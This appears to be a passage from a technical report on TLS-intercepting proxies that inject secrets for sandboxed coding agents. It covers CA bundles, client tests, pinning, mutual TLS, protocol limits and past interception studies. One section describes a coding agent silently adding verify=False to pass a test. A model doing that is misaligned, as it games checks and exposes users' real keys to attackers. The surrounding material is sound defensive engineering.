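| Node.js | Mozilla's and the proxy's | Works | Works |
| Debian's Python with urllib | The proxy's and the default directory's | Works | Works |
| Go 1.27 on macOS | The proxy's only | Works | Certificate error |

The result is confusing because the connection fails only when the proxy does not intercept it. Someone testing only with Node or only against GitHub would not notice the problem. AgentProxy's manual instructions create the same conflict because they point four CA variables at the proxy's certificate, but the proxy passes through every domain that isn't on its interception list.

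The repair is a file that contains both the public CAs and the proxy's. Certificate files in the common PEM format are plain text with a marker before and after each certificate, so joining two files is enough. On Debian or Ubuntu:

```sh
cat /etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt \
    "$HOME/.mitmproxy/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem" > "$HOME/agent-ca.pem"

eval $(sproxy env)
export REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE="$HOME/agent-ca.pem"
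export CURL_CA_BUNDLE="$HOME/agent-ca.pem"
export SSL_CERT_FILE="$HOME/agent-ca.pem"
codex
```

The combined bundle then looks like this, with the public CAs first:

```
-----BEGIN CERTIFICATE-----
(a public CA)
-----END CERTIFICATE-----
(more public CAs, in the same form)
-----BEGIN CERTIFICATE-----
(the proxy's CA)
-----END CERTIFICATE-----
```

The order of the commands matters because `sproxy env` sets the same variables, and the later value replaces the earlier one. `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` can stay as it was because it only adds certificates to those Node.js already trusts.

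Nextstrain's guide allows one exception, when a mandatory proxy intercepts every connection and its CA is the only one a client needs. Trusting only that CA then has an advantage, because a program that bypasses the proxy will reject the real server's certificate before it sends anything. This works only for programs that follow the CA variable, so it can reveal a mistake but wouldn't stop a hijacked agent.

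### What fnox's developers tested

Unlike most vendors, fnox's developers publish which clients work with their proxy. They tested six clients on x86-64 Linux against a real HTTPS API. fnox set the proxy variables, including NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY, and five variables for the CA: CURL_CA_BUNDLE, DENO_CERT, NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS, SSL_CERT_FILE and REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE. Each client sent a placeholder in a header, and each time fnox logged that the proxy had inserted the secret.

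| Client | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| curl | 8.5.0 | Works |
| wget | 1.21.4 | Works |
| Python (urllib) | 3.12.3 | Works |
| Node.js (fetch and https) | 24.22.1 | Works |
| Go (net/http) | 1.27.2 | Works |
| git | 2.53.0 | Used the proxy and trusted its CA |

All six also sent the password that fnox puts in the proxy's address to prevent other users of the machine from using the proxy. git sends it only after the proxy requests authentication, and the others send it with their first request.

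The developers say they did not test the JavaScript runtimes Deno and Bun, the Java virtual machine, Microsoft's .NET, Rust programs with built-in CAs, versions of Node that ignore NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY, macOS or Windows. Java and Rust are the most important gaps for coding agents. Java and some Rust programs read none of the five variables.

The results are good evidence that the usual command-line tools work on Linux, but they are weaker evidence for Python than the table makes them look. The Python test used urllib, which takes its CAs from OpenSSL, but many Python programs use requests, which takes them from certifi. The test therefore didn't exercise REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE. It also covered only intercepted connections, so it would not have found the passthrough failure described above.

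### Installing the CA in the image or at launch

An operator can put the CA into the sandbox's image, the stored file system from which each new sandbox starts. For a Debian-based container this takes two lines in the build file, provided that the image includes the ca-certificates package:

```
COPY proxy-ca.crt /usr/local/share/ca-certificates/
RUN update-ca-certificates
```

Every program that reads the operating system's store then trusts the proxy, regardless of its environment variables. Nextstrain recommends this approach for a CA that all software on a computer needs, because it is generally more reliable over time than configuring each application. The approach doesn't cover certifi, Node's built-in list and possibly Java's cacerts. Setting REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE to /etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt and NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA to 1 in the image covers the first two. The system file contains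 the public CAs as well as the proxy's, so pointing Python's requests library at it doesn't break passthrough.

A CA built into the image must exist before the build, and every sandbox made from the image trusts it. That doesn't suit kz-proxy or fnox, which create a new CA for each sandbox or session. It works better for a proxy with a stable root, such as the shared proxy in Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, which has one root CA per organisation. The longer a CA lasts and the more sandboxes trust it, the more an attacker could do with its private key.

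The alternative is to supply the certificate when the sandbox starts. Infisical's launcher downloads the root certificate and points six variables at it: the five that fnox uses and GIT_SSL_CAINFO, which is git's own. For containers, the secrets tool varlock mounts the proxy's certificate read-only, as varlock's *Sandboxing* describes. fnox leaves this step to the user, who must pass the variables into the container and mount the certificate at the same path that they name:

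```sh
docker run -e HTTPS_PROXY -e SSL_CERT_FILE \
  -v "$SSL_CERT_FILE:$SSL_CERT_FILE:ro" ...
```

The container must also have a network route to the proxy, and other clients need their own variables as well.

Setting environment variables at launch allows a new CA each time, but a program that doesn't inherit them won't trust the proxy's certificates. If a TLS handshake fails, varlock recommends checking that the variables reached the task's own environment and not only the shell that launched it. sudo usually clears most variables, so a command that works for an ordinary user may fail when run with sudo. Node also ignores NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS in some processes with special privileges, such as those running as setuid root.

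A start-up script can combine the two approaches. It adds the mounted certificate to the operating system's store with update-ca-certificates, then starts the agent. This gives each sandbox a fresh CA and still covers programs that read only that store. The script needs administrator rights inside the sandbox, and the update has to finish before the agent's first request.

On a Mac without a container, the operating system's certificate store applies to the user's whole account. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* sets variables for most tools but also prompts the user once for permission to add its CA to the login keychain. GitHub's command-line tool, gh, and other Go programs that use the system's store need this step. If the user declines, only those tools fail. Go 1.27 should make the keychain step unnecessary for tools rebuilt with it.

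### Two failures that look alike

If the agent's pull request fails and the proxy's log is empty, the client may have rejected the proxy's CA. In that case, the client connected to the proxy, received the leaf certificate and ended the handshake before sending its HTTP request, so neither the placeholder nor the text of the pull request left the sandbox.

Alternatively, the client may have ignored the proxy and connected directly to GitHub. In that case, it accepted GitHub's genuine certificate and sent the request with the placeholder. GitHub rejects the placeholder with error 401, which means the credential is missing or invalid. Node connected directly in fnox's test when the proxy variables weren't set, and older versions of Node do so even when they are. According to the Node guide, Node's standard http and https modules can use these variables only from versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0,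 and only when NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY or the matching command-line option is on.

A direct connection is the more serious security failure, because a program that reaches GitHub directly can reach other servers too. An operator who sees one should block direct connections and correct the client's settings.

The client's own error message is usually the quickest way to distinguish them. Python's requests reports CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED when it rejects the CA, and Node may report a self-signed certificate in the chain. A client that went around the proxy reports an ordinary 401, because its TLS connection succeeded. fnox's log helps with the remaining cases:

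| What the client reports | fnox's log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate error | No entry | The client rejected the CA |
| 401 from the service | No entry | The client connected directly and sent the placeholder |
| 401 from the service | `injected=[]` | The proxy found no placeholder in the permitted header or parameter |
| 401 from the service | `injected=["GITHUB_TOKEN"]` | GitHub refused the real token, perhaps because it had expired |
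| "Could not resolve host" or a failed connection | No entry | The client ignored the proxy and the sandbox blocked it |
| An error from the proxy | A refusal with its reason | No rule matched, or the client didn't send the proxy's password |

An empty log alone proves nothing. fnox's developers warn that it can also mean that logging is off, and fnox never logs passthrough connections. They suggest sending one request with the client in question and then reading the log:

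```sh
FNOX_AUDIT=on fnox proxy run -- your-client https://api.example.com/
fnox audit --command proxy
```

The test has to use the client that failed. A successful call with curl shows only that curl follows the proxy settings and trusts the CA, and the agent's Java build tool may do neither.

A sandbox that blocks direct connections and DNS makes these failures much easier to tell apart. Infisical blocks both in its local sandbox, partly so that a program that ignores the proxy fails with a visible error instead of silently connecting directly. "Could not resolve host" then points to the proxy settings, and a certificate error points to the CA settings. However, a client that follows the CA variable but ignores the proxy also reports a certificate error if it trusts only the proxy's CA and can still reach the real server. The certificate's issuer shows whether the connection was intercepted,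 because an intercepted connection presents a leaf certificate signed by the proxy's CA, while a direct one presents a certificate from a public CA.

### Why turning verification off is a dangerous repair

Most clients have an option that turns off certificate verification. In curl it is `-k`, in Python's requests library `verify=False`, and in Node the environment variable `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`. The client still encrypts the connection, but it accepts any certificate from anyone.

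On an intercepted connection, this adds relatively little risk if the proxy is on the same machine. The client holds only a placeholder, and the proxy still checks GitHub's certificate before it sends the real token. If the proxy is on another host, as with Infisical's shared proxy, an attacker on the network between them could pose as the proxy. The attacker could then read the agent's requests, including any source code in them, and send back false responses.

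The risk is greater on passthrough connections, where only the client checks the server's certificate. Node's variable turns off this check for every connection a process makes, and any programs the process starts normally inherit the setting. Someone on the network path could then pose as a package registry and give the agent malicious code to install, unless the package manager checks the download against a known hash.

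A coding agent may also add `verify=False` to the repository, disabling certificate checks to make a test pass. That line may reach production, where the program probably holds a real API key and connects without a proxy, so an attacker who poses as the API server receives the key. An injecting proxy can't prevent this. It also can't detect from the handshake whether a client checked its certificate, because no TLS message reports it.

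The developers of these tools advise against turning off verification. curl's documentation says "never" to skip it in production, and Node's manual strongly discourages setting the variable. Many programmers know how to do it anyway. The forum user whose `requests` calls failed wrote that `verify=False` worked but wanted to avoid it, and a lesson in Real Python's *SSL Certificate Verification* teaches the setting with a call to GitHub's API. These examples show that the workaround is easy to find, but not how often people use it. Neither involves a coding agent, but an agent that meets a certificate error can make the same one-line change, perhaps without the user noticing.

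Testing the suspected cause with certificate verification left on is safer. `curl --cacert proxy-ca.pem https://api.github.com` makes one request using the proxy's CA certificate for verification. If that works where plain curl failed, the CA is missing from curl's store, and the operator can add it. An automated check can also search the agent's changes for `verify=False`, `curl -k`, `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` and other settings that disable verification before anyone merges them.

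## What breaks when a program pins its certificates or depends on the original connection?

Installing the proxy's CA is enough for a client that accepts any certificate from a CA in its trust store. But a client that pins certificates accepts only certificates or keys that its developer or user listed in advance, and rejects any other, even one signed by a trusted CA. Other programs accept the proxy's certificate but need something that exists only on a direct connection, such as the client's own certificate or a newer version of HTTP.

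### Pinning and built-in CA lists

People often use "pinning" to mean only that a program has its own list of CAs. LangChain, for example, points the usual CA variables in its sandboxes at a file that includes the proxy's CA, so that tools that "pin their own bundle" still work. A tool that pinned in the strict sense would reject the proxy's certificate regardless of those variables.

Cato Networks, which sells TLS inspection to companies, mixes up certificate pinning and a missing CA in its support article *Fixing TLS inspection Issues for Claude Code*. The article says developer tools such as Claude Code may reject inspected connections because they use certificate pinning or their own TLS implementation, but its sample error, SELF_SIGNED_CERT_IN_CHAIN, points to a missing CA. fnox's documentation even uses Claude Code as its first example of a program to run behind the proxy, though the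 developers don't list it among the clients they have tested.

The distinction between a missing CA and pinning matters because one setting can usually fix a missing CA. If a program still refuses the connection when the proxy's CA is definitely in the list it reads, pinning is the likely cause.

### How a program checks a pin

The usual definition of a pin comes from a standard for browsers. Evans (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, hashes one field of a certificate, called the Subject Public Key Info. The field contains the public key and an identifier for its algorithm. The hash covers the field in its standard binary encoding, DER:

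pin = base64(SHA-256(DER(Subject Public Key Info)))

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, or 44 characters in base64. The pin covers the key instead of the whole certificate so that a server's operator can renew the certificate without invalidating the pin, as long as the key stays the same. A program that pins the whole certificate breaks at every renewal.

These commands fetch GitHub's certificate and compute the pin of its key. They have to run outside the sandbox, because behind a transparent proxy they would return the pin of the proxy's leaf certificate.

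```sh
openssl s_client -connect api.github.com:443 \
    -servername api.github.com </dev/null 2>/dev/null |
  openssl x509 -noout -pubkey |
  openssl pkey -pubin -outform der |
  openssl dgst -sha256 -binary |
  openssl base64
```

A client that follows the standard first checks the certificate chain as usual. It then computes the pin of every certificate in the chain and continues only if at least one pin is on its list. An operator can therefore pin the key of the server, an intermediate certificate or the root.

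Suppose a program pins the key of GitHub's intermediate certificate, I, and a backup key, B. The genuine chain has a leaf, an intermediate and a root, with pins L, I and R. The proxy's chain has a newly minted leaf and the proxy's CA, with pins L′ and C. The two checks are

{L, I, R} ∩ {I, B} = {I}, so the client continues

{L′, C} ∩ {I, B} = ∅, so the client ends the connection

The proxy generated both of its keys itself, so the chance that either hash matches a pin is about 1 in 10^77.

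The proxy can't get around a pin by copying GitHub's certificates or public key. It could add the genuine intermediate to the chain it sends, but the standard requires clients to ignore certificates that play no part in validating the leaf. It could also put GitHub's public key in a leaf certificate signed by its own CA, which would match a pin on GitHub's leaf key. But the proxy would then have to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which only GitHub has.

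The client checks the pin before it sends any HTTP, so the proxy's log shows no request, just as with a missing CA. The client's error message is more useful because it can distinguish the two failures. For example, curl's `--pinnedpubkey` option compares the key in the server's leaf certificate with a pin that the user supplies. The command exits with code 90 if they differ and code 60 if it doesn't trust the CA.

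### Why browsers gave up pinning by header

Evans's standard let a website send its pins in an HTTP header called Public-Key-Pins, along with how long they applied, in seconds. A browser that saw the header stored the pins and enforced them on later visits. The standard was meant to limit the damage from a CA that issued a certificate to the wrong party.

HTTP public key pinning required each site to pin at least one backup key outside its current chain, in case it lost the main one, but this didn't make the system safe to use. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed that Chrome remove it. Site operators couldn't easily choose pins that would work for everyone, because browsers trusted different CAs and the CAs changed their own intermediates. A wrong choice could lock visitors out until the pins expired. An attacker who briefly obtained a false certificate could also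 send pins for their own keys, after which browsers would refuse the real site. Palmer cited an August 2016 count that found the pinning header on only 375 of the million most visited sites.

Chrome removed the header in version 72, released in January 2019. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* gives low adoption, denial of service and hostile pinning as the reasons. Firefox disabled it later. Chrome also had built-in pins for a few organisations, including Google, Facebook and Dropbox. Palmer planned to keep these pins until Chrome required public logging of all publicly trusted certificates.

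None of this pinning would have stopped an injecting proxy. The standard allowed a browser to skip the check when a chain ended in a CA that the user had installed. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all skipped the check for locally installed roots, contrary to a widespread belief that key pinning prevents interception. (Palmer lists Safari as having no pinning at all, which would also let the proxy through.) An agent that drives a Chromium browser inside the sandbox therefore needs only the proxy's CA in the store that the browser reads.

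### Which of an agent's tools pin

Most tools that coding agents use to call APIs don't pin certificates by default. All six clients in the fnox tests accepted certificates that the proxy had just generated, which a pinning client would have rejected. curl, wget and git can pin, but only if a user sets the option. Separate instructions from Cato Networks cover the command-line tools of three cloud providers. To make Azure's and Google's tools work under inspection, an administrator adds Cato's CA to each tool's bundled certifi list. For AWS's tool, the administrator sets AWS_CA_BUNDLE. These changes wouldn't work if the tools pinned their providers' keys.

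Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does not pin its certificates, according to a reply on the company's forum. A user who could not inspect Cursor's traffic had asked whether pinning was preventing it. The usual causes, according to the reply, are an untrusted CA or a proxy that handles HTTP/2 badly.

Real pinning is more common in software that connects only to its own vendor. Microsandbox, which runs agents in small virtual machines, lists the usual cases in its *TLS interception* documentation. They are update channels, such as those of browsers and macOS, and package mirrors and vendor SDKs (libraries for calling a vendor's service) that ship with a pinned signing CA. Cisco finds pinning mostly in desktop and mobile apps, since modern browsers have removed it. The company exempts known cases from decryption for all customers of its Umbrella web filter.

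Apple's software is the best-documented example. Nerdcore Australia's *Use Apple products on enterprise networks*, a repost of Apple's guidance for administrators, warns that connections to Apple's services fail if they use HTTPS interception. Check Point's *Login failures for Apple devices when HTTPS Inspection is enabled* (2016) describes devices behind a Check Point gateway that lost access to Xcode, iCloud and software upgrades after moving to iOS 9. The devices also failed when the gateway was set to bypass inspection, so pinning may not fully explain the problem. An agent that builds iPhone apps on a Mac could have similar failures when it downloads Apple's tools, but an agent in a Linux container rarely would.

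An SDK can also let the developer decide whether to pin. OneTrust, a compliance software company, offers a `pin_sha256` setting in an SDK for its AI products. If a developer sets it, the SDK refuses to connect whenever the server's key pair changes, which always happens behind an intercepting proxy. The developer must then update the pin.

This evidence comes mainly from support pages by vendors, who had little reason to distinguish pinning from other certificate errors. Still, it supports suspecting the trust store first when command-line tools fail, and pinning first when updaters or Apple's services fail.

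### Three remedies and what they cost

With passthrough, the proxy leaves the connection to a host encrypted, so the client gets the server's genuine certificate and the pin matches. Docker has a `--bypass-host` option for this, and microsandbox has `--tls-bypass`. However, the proxy can't inject a secret into a connection it passes through. This doesn't affect a pinned updater that needs no secret, but a pinned SDK that needs an API key will send its placeholder to the real server and get an error.

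The exemption also applies to every program that calls the host, not just the one that pins. If a pinned SDK and an ordinary Python script both call api.example.com, exempting the host lets the SDK connect, but the proxy no longer adds secrets to the script's requests.

If a program lets the user choose its pins, the user can add the proxy's key, but whether this works depends on which keys the program compares and how long the proxy keeps them. A program that checks the whole chain can pin the key of the proxy's CA. By default, microsandbox keeps one CA on each host computer and reuses it for every sandbox, so the pin stays valid. fnox creates a new CA for every session, so a launch script would have to compute a new pin each time. curl compares only the leaf certificate's key, and kz-proxy generates a new leaf key for every tunnel, so no pin chosen in advance can work when curl connects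 through kz-proxy.

Changing the pin also removes the protection the developer wanted. The program now accepts the proxy, and the proxy may accept a certificate for the real server from any public CA. To restore the protection, the proxy would have to check the original pin on its upstream connection.

An operator can remove the pin from the program. For an open-source tool, this may take a small change and a rebuild, but for other programs it means altering the compiled code. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* lists tools that do this, including apk-mitm, which strips pinning from Android app packages, and ssl-kill-switch2, which disables it in iOS and macOS programs. These tools are for phones and Macs, whereas most agent sandboxes run Linux. A patched program may also fail its signature check, and the next update will restore the pin. Patching makes sense for a researcher studying one app,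 but it's a poor way to run a group of agents.

If a program that pins its certificates needs a secret and none of these remedies is acceptable, the agent can often call the same API with an ordinary HTTP client. If it can't, the operator must put a real credential in the sandbox, preferably a short-lived one with minimal permissions.

### Other features that need the original connection

A program that doesn't pin certificates may still fail behind the proxy, depending on what it requires from the connection and how much of HTTP and TLS the proxy supports.

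| What the program or server relies on | Usual result of interception | What support would take |
|---|---|---|
| Client certificate (mutual TLS) | Fails | The proxy holds the client's certificate and private key |
| Token bound to a client certificate | Fails | The proxy presents that same certificate |
| Token bound to the TLS session | Fails | The proxy creates the binding for its own upstream connection |
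| Encrypted server name | Refused, or downgraded to a plaintext name | A client that retries without encryption |
| HTTP/3 | Downgraded to an older version | A proxy that intercepts QUIC |
| HTTP/2 | Often downgraded to HTTP/1.1 | HTTP/2 in the proxy |
| gRPC | Fails if the proxy speaks only HTTP/1.1 | HTTP/2 in the proxy |
| WebSocket | Depends on the proxy | Relaying the connection after its opening request |
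| A familiar TLS fingerprint | The server may block the request | A proxy that imitates the client's handshake |

### Mutual TLS and bound tokens

In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity with a certificate and private key. The server asks for a certificate during the handshake, and the client sends it with a signature over the handshake messages. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, often identifies its users this way, so a coding agent that deploys software may need mutual TLS.

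The client's signature is valid for only one handshake, so the proxy can't reuse the one it receives to authenticate to the real server. It can't make a new one without the client's private key either. The server therefore gets no usable certificate and refuses access. microsandbox doesn't support client certificates on intercepted connections and tells users to exempt hosts that require them. The connection then works, but the private key has to be inside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent can copy it.

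Moving the private key to the proxy fits the design better. The sandbox then connects to the proxy without a client certificate, and the proxy presents the certificate upstream, much as it adds an API key to a request. The interception tool mitmproxy can do this with its `client_certs` option. The operator has to configure which certificate the proxy uses for each host.

Some services bind an access token to the client's certificate. The token contains a hash of the certificate, and the server accepts the token only over a connection where the client has presented that certificate. An injecting proxy can use the token if it also holds the certificate. Otherwise the request fails, because the proxy's upstream connection has no certificate or the wrong one.

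Interception conflicts more deeply with schemes that bind a token to a single TLS session. In Token Binding, the client and server each derive the same value from their session keys, and the client signs it with a private key. When a proxy intercepts the connection, the client signs the value from its session with the proxy, but the server checks the signature against the value from its own session with the proxy. The two values differ, so a forwarded signature always fails.

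The US National Security Agency warned about this problem in a 2019 advisory on TLS inspection, but first named the wrong feature, HSTS, which tells browsers to use only HTTPS for a site. Netresec's *The NSA HSTS Security Feature Mystery* questioned the claim that November, after Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare suggested that the agency meant Token Binding. The agency corrected the advisory on 16 December. It now warns that inspection can cause the client, the server or both to reject sessions or tokens tied to the original connection. HSTS itself works behind a proxy as long as the client trusts the proxy's CA. If a browser doesn't trust the CA, HSTS prevents the user from clicking past the warning.

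Few agents will meet Token Binding, because browsers have largely abandoned it. Client certificates are the more likely problem, especially inside companies.

### Encrypted server names

Tracekit Box refuses connections with an encrypted ClientHello, and Ghosh warns that this may affect tools based on Chromium.

The reason may be that Chromium sends a dummy version of the encrypted field even when it has no key for the site. An observer can't tell the dummy from a real encrypted name, so the real ones are less conspicuous. A proxy that refuses every ClientHello with this field would therefore also refuse Chromium connections in which the visible name is the real one.

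An intercepting proxy can't decrypt the inner ClientHello, but it can complete the handshake with a leaf certificate for the outer name. Under the standard, a client that trusts this certificate concludes that the server doesn't support encrypted names. It abandons the connection and may retry with the real name in plaintext. This downgrade requires an extra handshake. If the client doesn't trust the proxy's CA for the outer name, the connection fails.

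Many programs in a sandbox will never reach this stage, because a client normally learns the server's encryption key from DNS, and a sandbox behind an explicit proxy may have no DNS.

### HTTP/3, HTTP/2 and gRPC

HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, which uses UDP, so a client in a sandbox that blocks UDP has to fall back to an older version of HTTP. The fallback usually works because clients often learn that a server supports HTTP/3 from a header in an earlier response over TCP.

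microsandbox's interception leaves QUIC traffic alone. If the sandbox's network rules permit UDP, a client that switches to HTTP/3 goes around the proxy and sends its placeholder to the real server. The failure can be confusing, because the first request may succeed over TCP and a later one fail over QUIC. Blocking UDP port 443 removes the problem.

HTTP/2 runs over TCP, so the proxy can intercept it, but it has to parse a more complex format in which many requests share one connection. fnox and Tracekit Box avoid this by using only HTTP/1.1 on the connections they decrypt. The downgrade is normally automatic because the client lists the HTTP versions it supports in its ClientHello and the proxy picks HTTP/1.1. API calls give the same results in either version, but a client that makes 20 calls at once typically needs 20 connections over HTTP/1.1 and only one over HTTP/2. Each connection requires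 its own handshake with the proxy.

A proxy that handles HTTP/2 badly is worse than one that refuses it. According to the answer about Cursor, shared HTTP/2 connections cause failures with many inspection tools. The answer recommends setting the editor's HTTP Compatibility Mode to HTTP/1.1.

gRPC is a system for calling functions on another computer, and many cloud services offer it. It normally requires HTTP/2. A gRPC client offers no older version in its ClientHello, so an HTTP/1.1 proxy has nothing to agree on and the connection fails. gRPC sends credentials as metadata, which are HTTP/2 headers, so a proxy that supports HTTP/2 can inject them. Sandbox0's *Network Policy*, the documentation of another agent sandbox, lists gRPC over TLS as supported on the condition that its proxy handles HTTP/2 correctly. It lists certificate pinning as unsupported.

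gRPC can still work with fnox or Tracekit Box on hosts whose traffic the proxy relays without decrypting, but the proxy can't add a credential to those requests. Many services also offer an ordinary HTTP interface, and some client libraries have a setting that selects it.

### WebSockets, uploads and ports

A WebSocket is a connection over which client and server can both send messages at any time. Some language model providers use WebSockets for live speech. The connection begins as an HTTP/1.1 request with an Upgrade header. If the server agrees, the two sides stop using HTTP and exchange WebSocket messages over the same connection.

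A WebSocket client usually sends its credential in the opening HTTP request, so an injecting proxy can replace the placeholder there and then relay the messages that follow. Injection is harder if the service expects the credential in the first WebSocket message, because the proxy then has to parse the WebSocket format and undo the masking that clients apply to the messages they send.

Tracekit Box refuses WebSockets on any host that receives a secret, because its search for secrets in responses doesn't cover upgraded connections. It also refuses partial responses from these hosts, which contain only a requested range of a file, probably because a server could split the secret across two responses. An agent therefore can't resume an interrupted download from these hosts. By default, other hosts on the allowlist are unaffected.

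fnox's published limits affect uploads more. HTTP/1.1 allows a client to send a request body in chunks without stating the total length first. fnox refuses chunked bodies on the connections it decrypts and requires a Content-Length header. This can stop `git push`. Git switches to chunked uploads when the data exceeds its `http.postBuffer` setting, which is 1 MiB by default, so a small commit may go through and a larger one fail. A user can raise the limit:

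```sh
git config http.postBuffer 8388608
```

Git then sends up to 8 MiB with a stated length, which is within fnox's default limit of 10 MiB. A larger push needs higher values for both settings. Downloads have no such limit. fnox also supports server-sent events, in which a server keeps one HTTP response open and adds to it. Language model APIs commonly use them to send text, so an agent's most frequent kind of request works normally.

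Whether a proxy can add a secret also depends on the port. fnox injects secrets only into HTTPS requests on port 443, so it can't add them to requests for a company's GitLab server on port 8443. microsandbox also intercepts only port 443 unless the user adds others, and relays TLS on any other port unchanged. OneTrust's sample server uses port 4443, so under microsandbox's defaults its pinned client would connect, but the proxy couldn't add a key.

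LangSmith relays SSH, PostgreSQL and other protocols unchanged on their own ports, but reserves ports 80 and 443 for HTTP and TLS. An agent therefore can't connect to GitHub's SSH service on port 443, a common workaround for networks that block SSH. Tracekit Box's first version supports only HTTP and HTTPS, so an agent that normally uses git over SSH has to switch to an HTTPS address.

### Servers that judge the TLS handshake

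A server can also detect the proxy by noticing that the TLS fingerprint doesn't match the User-Agent header. The fingerprint comes from the encryption methods and extensions listed in the ClientHello, which vary in content and order between programs. After interception, the server receives the proxy's fingerprint with the original client's User-Agent header, which names the browser or tool that supposedly sent the request.

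Durumeric and colleagues used this mismatch to detect interception. In early 2016 they collected the handshakes of four browser families and of many products that intercept TLS. None of the browsers shared a fingerprint with any of the 104 products they examined by hand. Among the products, only eight pieces of unwanted software, all built with the same toolkit, shared a fingerprint with each other. None of the four browsers had ever supported a TLS extension called Heartbeat, so its presence alone was enough to show that a connection presented as coming from one of them must have passed through a proxy.

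Browser fingerprints from 2016 no longer apply, but services that block bots still often compare a client's TLS fingerprint with its User-Agent. If an agent operates Chromium in the sandbox and the proxy is written in Go, the server receives a request with a Chrome User-Agent over a handshake typical of Go. The server may ask for a CAPTCHA or refuse the request, even though the same browser would have got through on a direct connection.

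An API that authenticates its callers by key has less reason to reject an unfamiliar TLS fingerprint, since scripts are its normal clients. The risk of rejection is greatest for a proxy that decrypts everything, because it also changes the fingerprint on ordinary websites that need no secret. A proxy that decrypts only traffic to hosts that need a secret leaves the browser's handshake unchanged everywhere else.

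For a host that needs both a secret and a browser's fingerprint, the proxy would have to imitate the client's handshake. Durumeric and colleagues noted that a proxy that copied the client's TLS parameters could escape their detection. But the proxy would have to offer every method the client offers and be able to carry out whichever one the server picks. Its developers would also have to update the imitation whenever the browser changes.

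## What did studies of corporate TLS inspection find, and which faults matter for agents?

An intercepting proxy takes over the client's job of securing the connection to the real server. Companies and antivirus vendors intercepted TLS for years before anyone built an injecting proxy. Researchers who tested intercepting products between 2015 and 2018 found that most secured the connection less well than a browser would have. Newer versions of TLS have removed some of these faults, but a proxy can still fail to verify the server's certificate, which is more dangerous in an injecting proxy than in a corporate inspection proxy.

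### How often proxies intercepted connections

Durumeric and colleagues measured interception by looking for TLS fingerprints that didn't match the browser. They examined 7.75 billion handshakes from three places:

| Where | When | Intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Popular e-commerce sites | August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
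| Cloudflare, US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The Firefox figure is the most reliable because only certain versions of Firefox contact the server where it was measured. The researchers couldn't see the User-Agent there, but a handshake that none of those versions could produce had probably passed through a proxy. The Cloudflare figure is the least certain. At first, 31% of Cloudflare's handshakes looked intercepted, partly because many bots pretend to be browsers. The researchers then removed rare fingerprints and kept only large US networks that mainly serve end users.

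All three rates were far above earlier estimates. A study of about 3 million connections to Facebook in early 2014 found interception in 0.2% of them. *TLS Proxies* (2014), which used a Google advertising campaign to test visitors' connections, found a rate of 0.4%. Both studies relied on Flash, which many mobile devices didn't support, and some companies that inspect traffic may also have blocked Facebook.

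To measure the effect on security, Durumeric and colleagues graded handshakes from A to F. An A meant the connection was as good as a modern browser's, a C meant it was open to a known attack, and an F meant an attacker on the network path could intercept and decrypt it. They compared the browser's grade with the grade of the handshake that reached the server.

The figures in the table above come from the paper's results section and are probably correct. The paper's introduction gives higher shares of connections made less secure: 97% for Firefox, 32% for e-commerce and 54% for Cloudflare. But the lower figures agree with the paper's detailed breakdown of grades, and Bursztein, a co-author, also gives 65% for Firefox and 45% for Cloudflare in a later summary (*Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*).

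Corporate devices did worse than interception software in general. Some network proxies add identifying headers to the requests they forward. Among intercepted e-commerce connections with these headers, 62.3% were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been, and 58.1% were severely broken.

The researchers also tested twelve corporate products with their default settings between January and March 2016. Only Blue Coat's product received an A, because it copied the browser's list of ciphers. Six received a C and five an F. Microsoft's product didn't validate certificates, WebTitan's had broken validation, and Check Point's accepted expired certificates. Administrators could have made many of these products safer, but the settings were confusing. Cisco's device, for example, had an undocumented text box for the list of ciphers.

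These grades show which attacks were possible, not how often they happened. Interception improved security for 4.1% of the intercepted e-commerce connections and 14.0% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections, mostly because the proxy was more modern than an old browser.

### Superfish and antivirus software

The best-known failure became public in February 2015. Superfish, a program preinstalled on some Lenovo laptops, intercepted TLS connections to insert advertisements into web pages. It used a toolkit from Komodia that gave every copy of a product the same root certificate and private key. The key was easy to extract because its passphrase was stored as readable text in the program's files. Anyone with the key could sign a certificate for a bank's website that a laptop with Superfish would accept. Komodia's software also failed to validate servers' certificates properly, so an attacker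 didn't necessarily need the key.

In November 2015, two Dell laptop models turned out to have a simpler form of the same fault. Dell had shipped them with an identical root certificate and its private key.

*Killed by Proxy* (de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, 2016) found similar problems in antivirus and parental-control programs. The study screened 55 Windows products and examined the 14 that installed a root certificate, 12 of which intercepted TLS. Between March and August 2015, four of these products let an attacker on the network impersonate any server as soon as the user installed them. Two more did so once the user turned on TLS filtering. One antivirus program verified certificates until its licence expired and then accepted all of them. The expired licence also stopped the automatic update that would have fixed this.

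The injecting proxies described so far generate their own CA for each session, computer or organisation, so they avoid Superfish's fault of using one key for every installation. But a developer of an injecting proxy could still leave out the same check.

### Network appliances in 2017 and 2018

The most thorough tests of certificate checking are in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018), which examined thirteen appliances between July 2017 and March 2018 using 32 certificate tests. Four of the appliances accepted any certificate by default. One of the four, made by Comodo, still did after the researchers turned on verification in its settings.

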